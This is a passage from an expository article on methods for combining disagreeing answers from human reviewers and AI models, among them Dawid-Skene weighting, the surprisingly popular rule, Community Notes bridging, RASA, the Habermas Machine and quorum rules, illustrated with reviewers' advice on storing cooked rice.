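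This confidence may be unjustified. H and J gave the same answer to all five questions, which could mean that both are good judges or that J copied H. The calculation gives the same result in both cases. Braylan and colleagues call the method's reliance on agreement between respondents "a popularity contest for labels".

### How much data Dawid-Skene needs

The method cannot help with the rice question alone, because one question is not enough to show how accurate each respondent usually is. There is no fixed minimum number of questions, but the ranges for ten and a hundred test questions give a rough idea of how many are needed. Estimates are more uncertain without an answer key.

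More categories require more data because, with *K* categories, each person's matrix has *K*(*K* − 1) numbers to estimate, which is 2 for two categories, 20 for five and 90 for ten. Rare categories also require more data. If one reply in ten is unsafe, a hundred judgments from a reviewer include only about ten that show how they label unsafe replies. Braylan and colleagues describe a simpler variant, ZenCrowd, which estimates one reliability figure per person and so works better with sparse data.

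If everyone is equally accurate, everyone gets the same weight and the result is a majority vote. A well-designed method should also stay close to majority voting when it has little data. Otherwise, a person who happened to agree with the others on a few questions can get too much weight. Braylan and colleagues include staying close to majority voting on little data in a set of tests for aggregation software.

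Dawid-Skene can do worse than majority voting when many people make the same mistakes. It then gives more weight to those people and less to the people who are right, even on questions where the accurate group would have won a majority vote. Including some questions with known answers helps to prevent this. Braylan and colleagues report that even a few such questions can improve accuracy, especially when each question has few replies. They also cite earlier researchers who consider these questions essential when respondents are generally unreliable or share a bias.

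Benchmarks have mostly favoured the method. Braylan and colleagues cite three comparisons from 2013 and 2017 that found it among the best performers. Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024), in *SkillAggregation*, applied it to the verdicts of up to ten small AI models. It beat majority voting on all three tasks: spotting invented content in dialogues, judging whether answers were true, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. On two tasks, they had already excluded models that did little better than guessing, which probably made majority voting harder to beat. Their own method, which also uses the text of the question, did best on most tasks.

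These gains show that weighting can help even when its assumptions do not fully hold. Dawid-Skene assumes that errors are independent given the true answer. This is doubtful for AI models, since the nine that Kohli tested were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that needs no record of past answers. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. With two options, the rule selects the option that gets more votes than respondents predicted, even if it gets fewer votes than the other.

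The rule uses the fact that people who know something uncommon often know that it is uncommon. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can guess that many others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe the capital is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with simple models of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The models assume perfectly rational respondents. The average predictions in the table follow from the other figures.

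| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Answer that beats its prediction | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical for both questions, so no rule that uses only those can get both right. But people's predictions of the vote differ between the questions. For Philadelphia, people predicted that 81 percent would answer "yes" and 19 percent "no", but 67 percent answered "yes" and 33 percent "no". "No" wins because it got more votes than predicted, and it is the correct answer even though the majority chose "yes".

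In the model, respondents know how people would vote in each possible case. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95 percent would say "yes", and if it were not, 67 percent would. Respondents don't know which case is real, so they predict a percentage between the two. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so the right answer always gets more votes than predicted. Real people do not know these percentages, but the rule still works if they underestimate the vote for the right answer.

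Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48 percent fewer on questions about US state capitals. On the 290 questions where they measured confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than voting weighted by confidence.

The surprisingly popular rule also helped with pricing art, where people seldom guess that an unfamiliar work is expensive. For a $100,000 artwork, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 percent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 percent.

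The rule reduced errors by only 14 percent on general knowledge questions answered by Mechanical Turk workers. Most of the predictions were close to an even split, which makes the rule behave much like majority voting. In simulations with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the rule's advantage was statistically significant only 40 percent of the time, so a small study that finds no benefit is weak evidence against the rule.

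Respondents can manipulate the result by deliberately predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to a scoring method that rewards honest answers and predictions. In very small groups, a single vote can also change the result. "One day" got 60 percent of the five rice votes, so "four days" would win if the average prediction for "one day" were 65 percent. But one reviewer changing sides would move the vote share by 20 points, which is four times the 5-point gap between the vote and the prediction.

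### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows a note to the public only if it gets the right kind of support.

X first used a majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reconstructs this rule as requiring "Helpful" ratings from at least 84 percent of a note's raters. But raters tended to approve notes from their own political side, so a side with enough raters could decide which notes the public saw. On February 28, 2022, X changed to a *bridging* rule, which looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

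The system records the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with this formula:

rating = *μ* + *h*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*g*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings and *h*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is. The *factors* *f*ᵤ and *g*ₙ place the rater and note *n* on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. The *note intercept*, *i*ₙ, is the support for the note that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains.

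The system receives no information about raters' politics. It finds the values that best fit the existing ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors. When shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the calculation therefore tends to attribute that support to the factors, which keeps the intercept low.

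Suppose 80 raters on one side (*f* = 1) and 20 on the other (*f* = −1) rate two notes, *μ* is 0.2, and everyone is equally generous. Ignoring the penalties, the results are:

| | Helpful, larger side | Helpful, smaller side | Helpful, all raters | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Note 2 | 60 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74% | 0.525 | 0.025 |

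Both notes have the same overall support. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic rule, under which a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40, so only note 2 passes. Notes with an intercept below −0.05 count as unhelpful, though Bertani and colleagues use a cut-off of −0.08, and the exact rules have changed over time. These thresholds apply only after a note has at least five ratings from raters who have each rated at least ten notes.

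X has since added several models, including some for particular topics and groups of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos list other current requirements, including a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly one-sided notes whatever their intercept. According to the Community Notes documentation, X also gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying notes that people with different points of view will find helpful.

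A developer could apply the same principle to the rice replies. If, as assumed earlier, A, B and E followed British advice and C and D American advice, neither time limit has votes from both groups. "Cool it quickly" has one vote from each group (E and D), and nobody opposed it. A bridging rule might therefore return the advice on cooling and leave out the time limit. The developer would need to know the groups in advance, because five people are far too few to estimate factors.

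### Notes that never get a verdict

Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and keeps it unless the system finds enough agreement. The note can then become "Currently Rated Helpful", which makes it public, or "Currently Rated Not Helpful". *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that later ratings can return a published note to "Needs More Ratings" and remove it from public view.

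The name of the default status is misleading. Purnell (2026) explains in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that the status covers two kinds of note. Some have too few ratings, which is a null result. Others may have dozens of mostly favourable ratings, but the system blocks them because the support comes mainly from one side. This is closer to a negative result, though ratings from the other side could still change the outcome.

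X began admitting AI-written notes in 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. Purnell compared notes from September 2025 to March 2026:

| Status | Human-written notes (392,451) | AI-written notes (31,464) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs More Ratings | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Currently Rated Helpful | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Currently Rated Not Helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| No status yet | 7.4% | 8.2% |

Overall, 79 percent of the notes were still waiting for more ratings and fewer than 14 percent had a verdict, though some of the newest would have got one later. Over a longer period, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85 percent of 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024.

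AI-written notes grew from 0.2 percent of new notes in September 2025 to 12.7 percent in March 2026. Among notes with a verdict, raters found 88.8 percent of AI-written ones helpful and 68.5 percent of human-written ones. But Columbia Journalism Review found the two about equally likely to be rated helpful. It also found AI-written notes with serious errors, such as one that called President Trump a private citizen, which human raters had kept from publication.

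Purnell's comparison is not entirely fair to the human writers, because AI accounts can only write notes on posts they classify as misleading, whereas almost 18 percent of the human-written notes were on posts their writers considered not misleading. The AI-written notes may have been easier to agree on. Raters who disliked them most often said that the post did not need a note.

More recently, X has introduced collaborative notes, which AI drafts and people help revise. Ratings of one version may not apply to the next, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) calculates a separate intercept for each version.

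### What bridging costs

Bertani and colleagues found that bridging gave a verdict on fewer notes than the majority rule. They also had ten people judge 160 notes, half from before the change and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The notes that fail are often about the subjects people argue over most, and a true correction can fail simply because one side dislikes it. In the data from Andreou and Sirivianos, X published 27.2 percent of the notes about scams but only 6.7 percent of those about immigration. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, warns that bridging may neglect claims that are checkable but still contentious.

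Having few raters also limits how many notes are published. X published 7.76 percent of notes in Greek, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated a Greek publication rate of 11.68 percent, slightly above the overall rate. Most of the gap between Greek notes and all notes therefore came from a shortage of raters.

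The model may also need more than one scale of viewpoints. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second kind of disagreement, which they interpret as being about trust in institutions. Adding a second scale cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6 percent, while adding a third barely reduced it further. Among heavily rated notes that caused little political disagreement, X published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most.

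Adding the second scale to the model would not be enough to get those notes published, because their intercepts stayed low. X would also have to decide whether bridging means agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

### Whether weighting entrenches the majority

When any of these weights come from agreement instead of known answers, people who already agree with each other gain influence. Their view is then more likely to win, which seems to confirm that they were reliable. People who expect this may also stop reporting what they really think.

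Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for this effect in Community Notes. In September 2022, X introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

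They explain this with a simple model of a rater's choice:

reported rating = *ρ* × private opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × expected consensus

Suppose a rater privately scores a note 0 but expects the final consensus to be 1. If *ρ* is 0.7, they report 0.3, and if it is 0.4, they report 0.6. Under the model's assumptions, *ρ* is lower for controversial notes, so ratings reflect raters' own opinions less on the notes where those opinions would be most useful.

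The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. Bertani and colleagues also found that raters became less divided in the seven months after bridging began, almost entirely before Rating Impact could have had an effect. They suggest that raters had started to look past their political loyalties when judging notes. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether raters became fairer or merely learned which answers the system rewards, and X made other changes during the same period.

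Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by consistency instead of agreement. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings typically differ from its predictions, and gives more weight to people with smaller differences. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence if their disagreement is predictable. The weighting reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7 percent.

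But a predictable rater is not necessarily a good one. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that partisans can be very consistent. A rater who approves every note from their own side and rejects all others is easy to predict and so would get a high weight, although their ratings contain no information about quality.

Goyal and colleagues instead remove the effects of each rater's generosity and political leaning from their ratings, then measure how closely the adjusted ratings match the notes' estimated quality. Raters with a closer match get more weight. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on heavily rated notes. It also made the estimates harder for coordinated raters to shift in simulated attacks.

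This answers the objection only in part, because the quality estimate still comes from the raters. Goyal and colleagues found that their gains persisted with two scales of viewpoint, but if a minority disagrees for a reason the model does not include, such as distrust of institutions, the method may wrongly count its disagreement as poor judgement.

Questions with known answers avoid the circularity. They are hard to find for disputed political claims, but a developer checking advice about food can include some with answers from an official source, such as how long the British agency says rice keeps. A reviewer who gets those right keeps their weight even when everyone else disagrees.

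## Choosing one answer or writing a new one

Counting votes shows which claims have support, but the system still has to give the user a response. It can return one respondent's reply unchanged or write a new reply that draws on several. An unchanged reply contains only what a person wrote, but it leaves out whatever the others added. A new reply can include everyone's good points, but it may also omit some people's views or introduce claims that nobody made.

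### Choosing the most central reply

If every respondent uses different words, no reply gets more than one vote, but some replies are closer to the rest than others. Braylan and colleagues describe a simple rule that picks the reply with the *smallest average distance* to the others. The developer chooses a function *d* that measures how different two texts are. With *n* replies to a question, the score of reply *a* is

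(1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(*a*, *b*)

where the sum covers every other reply *b*. The reply with the lowest score wins.

The example has three English translations of an Urdu sentence about Hamas and Israel. The first two translations are that the two sides should "make peace" and that they should "reconcile", while the third ends in the garbled phrase "so the blood and evil". The distances are based on GLEU, which compares texts by the short word sequences they share.

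| Translation | Distance to first | Distance to second | Distance to third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.433 | 0.859 | 0.646 |
| Second | 0.433 | – | 0.876 | 0.655 |
| Third | 0.859 | 0.876 | – | 0.867 |

The first translation wins narrowly, and the garbled one is clearly the least central.

Li (2024), in *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, describes a rule that uses similarity instead. An encoder turns each reply into a vector, and the rule picks the reply *a* with the *greatest summed similarity* to the others:

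Σ sim(*a*, *b*)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. If the developer defines distance as 1 minus this similarity, the two rules always pick the same reply.

Neither rule considers who wrote a reply. Braylan and colleagues also describe a rule that considers nothing else. It measures how far each person's answers are from other people's across all the questions, and always returns the reply of the person with the lowest average. *Reliability Aware Sequence Aggregation* (RASA), a 2019 method that Li tested, uses both kinds of information. Like Dawid-Skene, it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating people's reliability:

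1. Convert every reply to a vector. For each question *i*, average the vectors to get a first estimate of the true answer, *ê*ᵢ.
2. Give each person *j* the weight *w*ⱼ = χ²(0.025, *N*ⱼ) / Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢⱼ − *ê*ᵢ‖², where *e*ᵢⱼ is the vector of their reply to question *i* and *N*ⱼ is the number of questions they answered.
3. Recalculate each estimate as a weighted average, *ê*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ.
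4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle, then return the reply closest to *ê*ᵢ.

The denominator is the person's total squared distance from the estimates. If two people answered the same number of questions and one has a quarter of the other's total, that person gets four times the weight. The numerator is a low percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which reduces the weight of people with few answers. It is 3.2 for 10 answers and 74 for 100, so someone with 100 answers gets 2.3 times the weight of someone with 10 who has the same average squared distance.

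In *An error consistency based approach to answer aggregation in open-ended crowdsourcing*, Chai, Sun and Wang (2022) also weight replies by their estimated error. They represent each reply with two vectors, one for its word combinations and one for the meaning of the whole sentence, and look for the result that makes the two error estimates most consistent.

### Why the most central reply can be wrong

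The most central reply is the most typical one, so it is wrong when the typical respondent is wrong. If one person answers "Harrisburg" and everyone else answers "Philadelphia", the first answer is far from the others, and RASA would also give that person less weight on other questions. As with Dawid-Skene, including some questions with known answers can correct those weights.

When respondents fall into two camps, the central reply may belong to neither. Suppose two rice reviewers say 24 hours, two say 96 and one says 60. The 60-hour reply differs from the others by 36 hours on average, while every other reply differs by an average of 45 hours, so the rule picks 60 hours even though only one person supports it.

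With the original five durations, the rule gives 24 hours, but A, B and E all gave that limit, so choosing among their replies requires a second criterion. B's reply also includes the instruction to reheat the rice only once, which has a single vote, while A's leaves out the advice on cooling.

Hoche and colleagues found that encoders can also rate contradictory answers as very similar. An encoder represents topic, style, wording and facts in the same vector, and "Rice keeps for one day in the fridge" differs little from "Rice keeps for four days in the fridge" except in the key fact.

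In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested how far wording can outweigh facts in similarity scores, using 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a near-copy with one fact changed (such as beryllium for magnesium), and a faithful rewrite in different words. A small encoder gave the near-copies an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals and the faithful rewrites 0.83. It scored the near-copy higher than the rewrite in 99.58 percent of sets, and still did so in about 71 percent after training on similar examples.

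The test was deliberately hard, and the rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals. On an ordinary collection of short sentence pairs, the same encoder gave an average similarity of 0.52 when one sentence followed from the other and 0.30 when they conflicted. The risk is therefore greatest when answers share a stock phrase and differ only in a number or a "not".

A developer can avoid most of these problems by using similarity only to choose the wording. The system groups the replies by claim, finds the winning claim, and then picks the most central of the replies that support it.

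### Letting people vote on the replies

Chorus, a chat assistant from Carnegie Mellon University, and its successor Evorus do not rely on text similarity, because people judge the replies. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, describe the procedure. When a user sends a message, workers recruited through Mechanical Turk propose replies and vote for or against each other's. Chatbots can propose replies too. Evorus sends a reply to the user once

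votes for − 0.5 × votes against ≥ 0.4 × number of active workers

Workers automatically vote for their own proposals, and each conversation has between one and five workers.

| Active workers | Score needed | Votes needed if nobody objects, including the proposer's own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2 |

This requires less than a majority, since two votes out of five are enough. When only one or two workers are active, a worker's own vote can send a reply to the user. About 22 percent of the workers' messages were sent at such times. Evorus also takes the first reply to reach the threshold, which may not be the best, and then removes the remaining proposals because they may no longer fit the conversation. Taking the first reply suits a chat in which the user is waiting, but a developer checking food safety advice can wait for more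 votes.

Huang and colleagues ran Evorus for five months with 80 users and 281 conversations. Workers chose automated replies 12.4 percent of the time, and the cost per message fell by 32.8 percent. *Crowd Workers, AI Make Conversational Agents Smarter* (Spice, 2018) reports that a session with the older Chorus cost $2.48 on average. These figures do not measure how often the chosen replies were correct.

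A second vote would show whether the other rice reviewers agree with B's advice on reheating, though their votes would no longer be independent. Evorus worsens this problem by paying workers a bonus for supporting replies that the group accepts, which gives them a reason to guess what the others will choose. A developer who uses a second vote should pay people the same however they vote.

### Language models as writers

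Li's experiment was an early test of whether a language model could write the combined answer. It used 450 Japanese sentences in three sets, and each sentence had about ten English translations by crowd workers. For each sentence, five other workers read the translations without seeing the original, inferred its meaning, and wrote a single translation. GPT-4 did the same task five times, with a different setting each time for how much its answers could vary.

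The table gives GLEU scores against a reference translation, where 1 means identical. "All texts" means the crowd translations plus everything the human aggregators and GPT-4 wrote.

| Method | Set J1 | Set T1 | Set T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crowd translator | 0.187 | 0.176 | 0.172 |
| Average human aggregator | 0.212 | 0.187 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4 as aggregator | 0.273 | 0.218 | 0.214 |
| Greatest summed similarity, crowd translations | 0.249 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
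| RASA, crowd translations | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.234 |
| Greatest summed similarity, all texts | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| RASA, all texts | 0.281 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Best crowd translator | 0.595 | 0.553 | 0.454 |
| Best human aggregator | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.684 |

GPT-4 beat the average translator and the average human aggregator, but the best people scored far higher. Some of them may have been lucky, since the human aggregators averaged only about 7 to 12 sentences each.

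Writing a new translation was not clearly better than choosing an existing one. On two of the three sets, RASA's choice from the crowd translations scored higher than GPT-4's own text. Adding human texts to GPT-4's before choosing raised the score in 17 of 18 comparisons. One likely reason is that GPT-4's five versions of a sentence varied so little, with an average GLEU of 0.74 to 0.78 with each other, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for the crowd translations. If GPT-4 misunderstood a sentence, running it again was unlikely to help. However, GPT-4 was much cheaper than the human aggregators, costing under 1 cent per sentence compared with about 36 cents.

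Li also tested a rule that averages the vectors and picks the nearest reply, and concluded that it was the worst of the three, but that conclusion is doubtful. If all the vectors have the same length, this rule must pick the same reply as the rule that picks the greatest summed similarity. The reported scores for mixed sets of texts also match the weighted averages of the scores for their parts almost exactly, as would happen if the calculation had averaged the quality of all the texts instead of picking one.

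Newer models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of early 2024, but a translation has more or less one right meaning, so combining conflicting answers is a different problem. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. In about 40 percent of the films, critics directly opposed each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing.

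In the first of two approaches tested, a model decides what to keep while it writes. GPT-5 and Qwen-14B did this reasonably well, but some other models did much worse. In the second, a model records each critic's verdict on each aspect, a formula finds the set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from the critics' own, and a model turns that set into prose. The second approach gave good results with all the models, and the weaker ones scored about as well as the stronger ones.

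If the total distance is a plain sum and the aspects are unconnected, the formula gives the same result as a majority vote on each aspect. It is more useful when claims are connected, because the developer can exclude contradictory sets of claims to avoid the discursive dilemma. But a film that 60 percent of critics found well paced may still be described simply as "well paced", so the writer also needs the vote counts.

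### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, writes statements for groups that disagree about social and political questions. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

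1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system holds a simulated election to decide which to put forward.
4. The members rank the statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

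The election rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, as "three days" and "four days" did in the plurality example.

In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, though they had some training and could earn a bonus, and they had no round of critiques to learn from. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

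The critiques seem to have improved the statements. Group members preferred the revised winner to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions based on their critiques above revisions the machine had written without the critiques.

To measure the influence of minorities, Tessler and colleagues used text vectors to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This measure is rough, because the opinions' positions on the scale correlated at only 0.64 with the positions people reported. It also shows only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could score as balanced and still leave out the minority's reasons.

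Groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not increase overall when members only read and rated each other's opinions. However, Tessler and colleagues warn that the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the rankings cannot show whether members reasoned their way to common ground or the model merely found wording that everyone could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts a philosophical objection from Volpe (2025), that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated these points, noting that a statement can describe a range of views and that people may endorse it as a fair record of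 a disagreement.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that minorities had influence only on average across the experiments, so an individual minority could still have had none. It proposes a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence every time.

People's approval of an AI-written text may also be a weak check on its accuracy. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to edit AI-written versions of their opinions until the text reflected what they thought. They changed the text only 23 percent of the time, and most edits were minor. Some people may have been satisfied with the text and others may not have bothered to edit it, and the developer of a similar system would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

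### What written summaries leave out and add

NatConfQA showed that models often fail to mention conflicts in what they read. When there are many respondents, a summary may also represent unusual opinions less well than common ones.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether their view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

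Many of these people held fairly common opinions, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. The average gaps for those opinions were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's smaller size did not cause the difference.

The gaps are consistent but small, and the scores came from a model the researchers had trained on 3,600 human evaluations. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with individual people's judgements, though the figure for the best general-purpose model was about 0.20. In a wider test with ten questions, summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

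One way to avoid a biased summary is to choose several original opinions that together represent the group. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for doing this. A common requirement is *justified representation*. If *n* people have *k* places to fill, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who support the same opinion must have at least one member who supports something on the final list. With two places for the five rice durations, a group needs three people to qualify, so C and D have no guarantee. With three places, two people are enough, so the list must include something that C or D supports.

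Models also add claims. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of AI-written summaries of clinical trials on six measures, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, at 2.29. They were based on trial records instead of pooled answers, and only one person scored them, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how often a model would add claims to respondents' answers.

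Checking for additions will not reveal omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that model judges of AI-written clinical notes check whether the contents of a note are correct but overlook what is missing. One judge in real use was even instructed not to count missing information as an error. A developer therefore needs one check that starts from the written text and another that starts from the respondents' claims.

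### Tying each sentence to its supporters

The table of claims by respondents makes both checks possible. The procedure below settles the content before anyone writes, as Aghaebe and colleagues recommend:

1. List each claim with its supporters and its opponents. The opponents are the people who support a claim that contradicts it.
2. Decide which claims to include, and record a reason for each one left out.
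3. Write each sentence from one or more of the included claims, and note which ones.
4. Go through the text sentence by sentence. Delete anything that the named supporters did not say, including invented reasons, conditions and words such as "most" or "experts".
5. Go through the table claim by claim. Each one must appear in the text or on the list of deliberate omissions.
6. Where a sentence joins several claims, check that it does not imply that the same people supported them all.

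An entailment model can do the first check in steps 4 and 5, testing whether the replies imply each sentence (step 4) and whether the text implies each claim (step 5). A person should still read short, important texts like this one.

A good response to the rice question might read:

> Our reviewers disagreed about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Of the five who gave a limit, three said one day and two said up to four days. Two advised cooling the rice quickly, one of them within an hour. One advised reheating it only once. Another said the limit depends on how fast the rice was cooled.

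The developer can trace every part of it:

| Part of the response | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Three said one day | A, B, E | C, D |
| Two said up to four days | C, D | A, B, E |
| Cool it quickly | D, E | None |
| Cool it within an hour | D | None |
| Reheat it only once | B | None |
| The limit depends on cooling | F | None |

The opening sentence is based on the first two rows, which contradict each other. If the developer adds the British or American advice, that sentence needs the agency's name instead of a list of supporters.

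A bad response might read:

> Experts agree that cooked rice keeps for one to four days, provided you cool it within an hour and reheat it only once, because each reheating lets bacteria multiply.

It is shorter and sounds more confident, but almost every part of it misrepresents the replies:

| Words | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Experts agree" | The reviewers split three to two, and nobody established that they were experts |
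| "one to four days" | No reviewer gave this range, and it hides the conflict |
| "provided you cool it within an hour" | D gave this as separate advice, while F linked the limit to cooling but named no time |
| "reheat it only once" | This was B's advice alone |
| "because each reheating lets bacteria multiply" | No reviewer gave this reason |

Several phrases resemble something a reviewer wrote, so a quick comparison with the replies might miss the errors. The sentence-by-sentence check would find the invented range, condition and reason. The claim-by-claim check would show that "keeps one day", the option with the most votes, was missing from the text.

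## When to report no consensus

The good response to the rice question told the user that the reviewers disagreed and left the time limit open. A person can make that choice for one question, but a developer with thousands of questions needs a rule for when to return a verdict and when to report no consensus. The rule has to distinguish a divided group from one that is too small to judge, and it should rarely count answers that match by chance as agreement.

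### A rule with a quorum and a threshold

Flater, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives such a rule. The simplest version covers a yes-or-no question. The developer sets two numbers in advance: the quorum *Q*, which is the number of votes needed for any verdict, and the threshold *T*, a share above one half. If *p* is the share of votes for "yes", there are four possible outcomes:

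| Votes cast | Share for "yes" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least *Q* | *p* ≥ *T* | Consensus for "yes" |
| At least *Q* | *p* ≤ 1 − *T* | Consensus for "no" |
| At least *Q* | 1 − *T* < *p* < *T* | Negative result |
| Fewer than *Q* | Any | Null result |

The difference between a null result and an even split in a large group matters because more replies may well turn the first into a verdict but will probably not resolve the second.

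With more than two options, the rule checks each one separately. Option *i* passes if the quorum is met and *V*ᵢ ≥ *TP*, where *V*ᵢ is its number of votes and *P* is the denominator. For a simple majority, *V*ᵢ must exceed *P*/2. If no option passes, the result is negative. Two options cannot both pass, because each would need more than half of the votes.

This version has no outcome for consensus against an option, since a vote for one option does not by itself show opposition to another. Suppose the model says that rice keeps for four days. Of seven reviewers, two say one day, two say two days, two say three and one says four. No limit has a majority, so the result is negative. But if the developer had asked whether rice keeps for four days, six of the seven would presumably have said no, a clear consensus against the model's advice. A developer who only wants to know whether the model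 was wrong should ask reviewers about its reply directly.

However, a series of yes-or-no votes is a poor way to choose among several limits. Flater points out that two incompatible options can both pass, that stopping at the first option to pass favours those voted on earlier, and that the group may reject every option.

### The rice vote under different settings

The developer must also decide what *Q* and *P* count. The quorum can count all replies, including abstentions, or only votes. The denominator can be any of the four that Flater lists, from everyone invited to only those who took a position. The table shows the results of several combinations for the rice replies, which include three votes for "one day".

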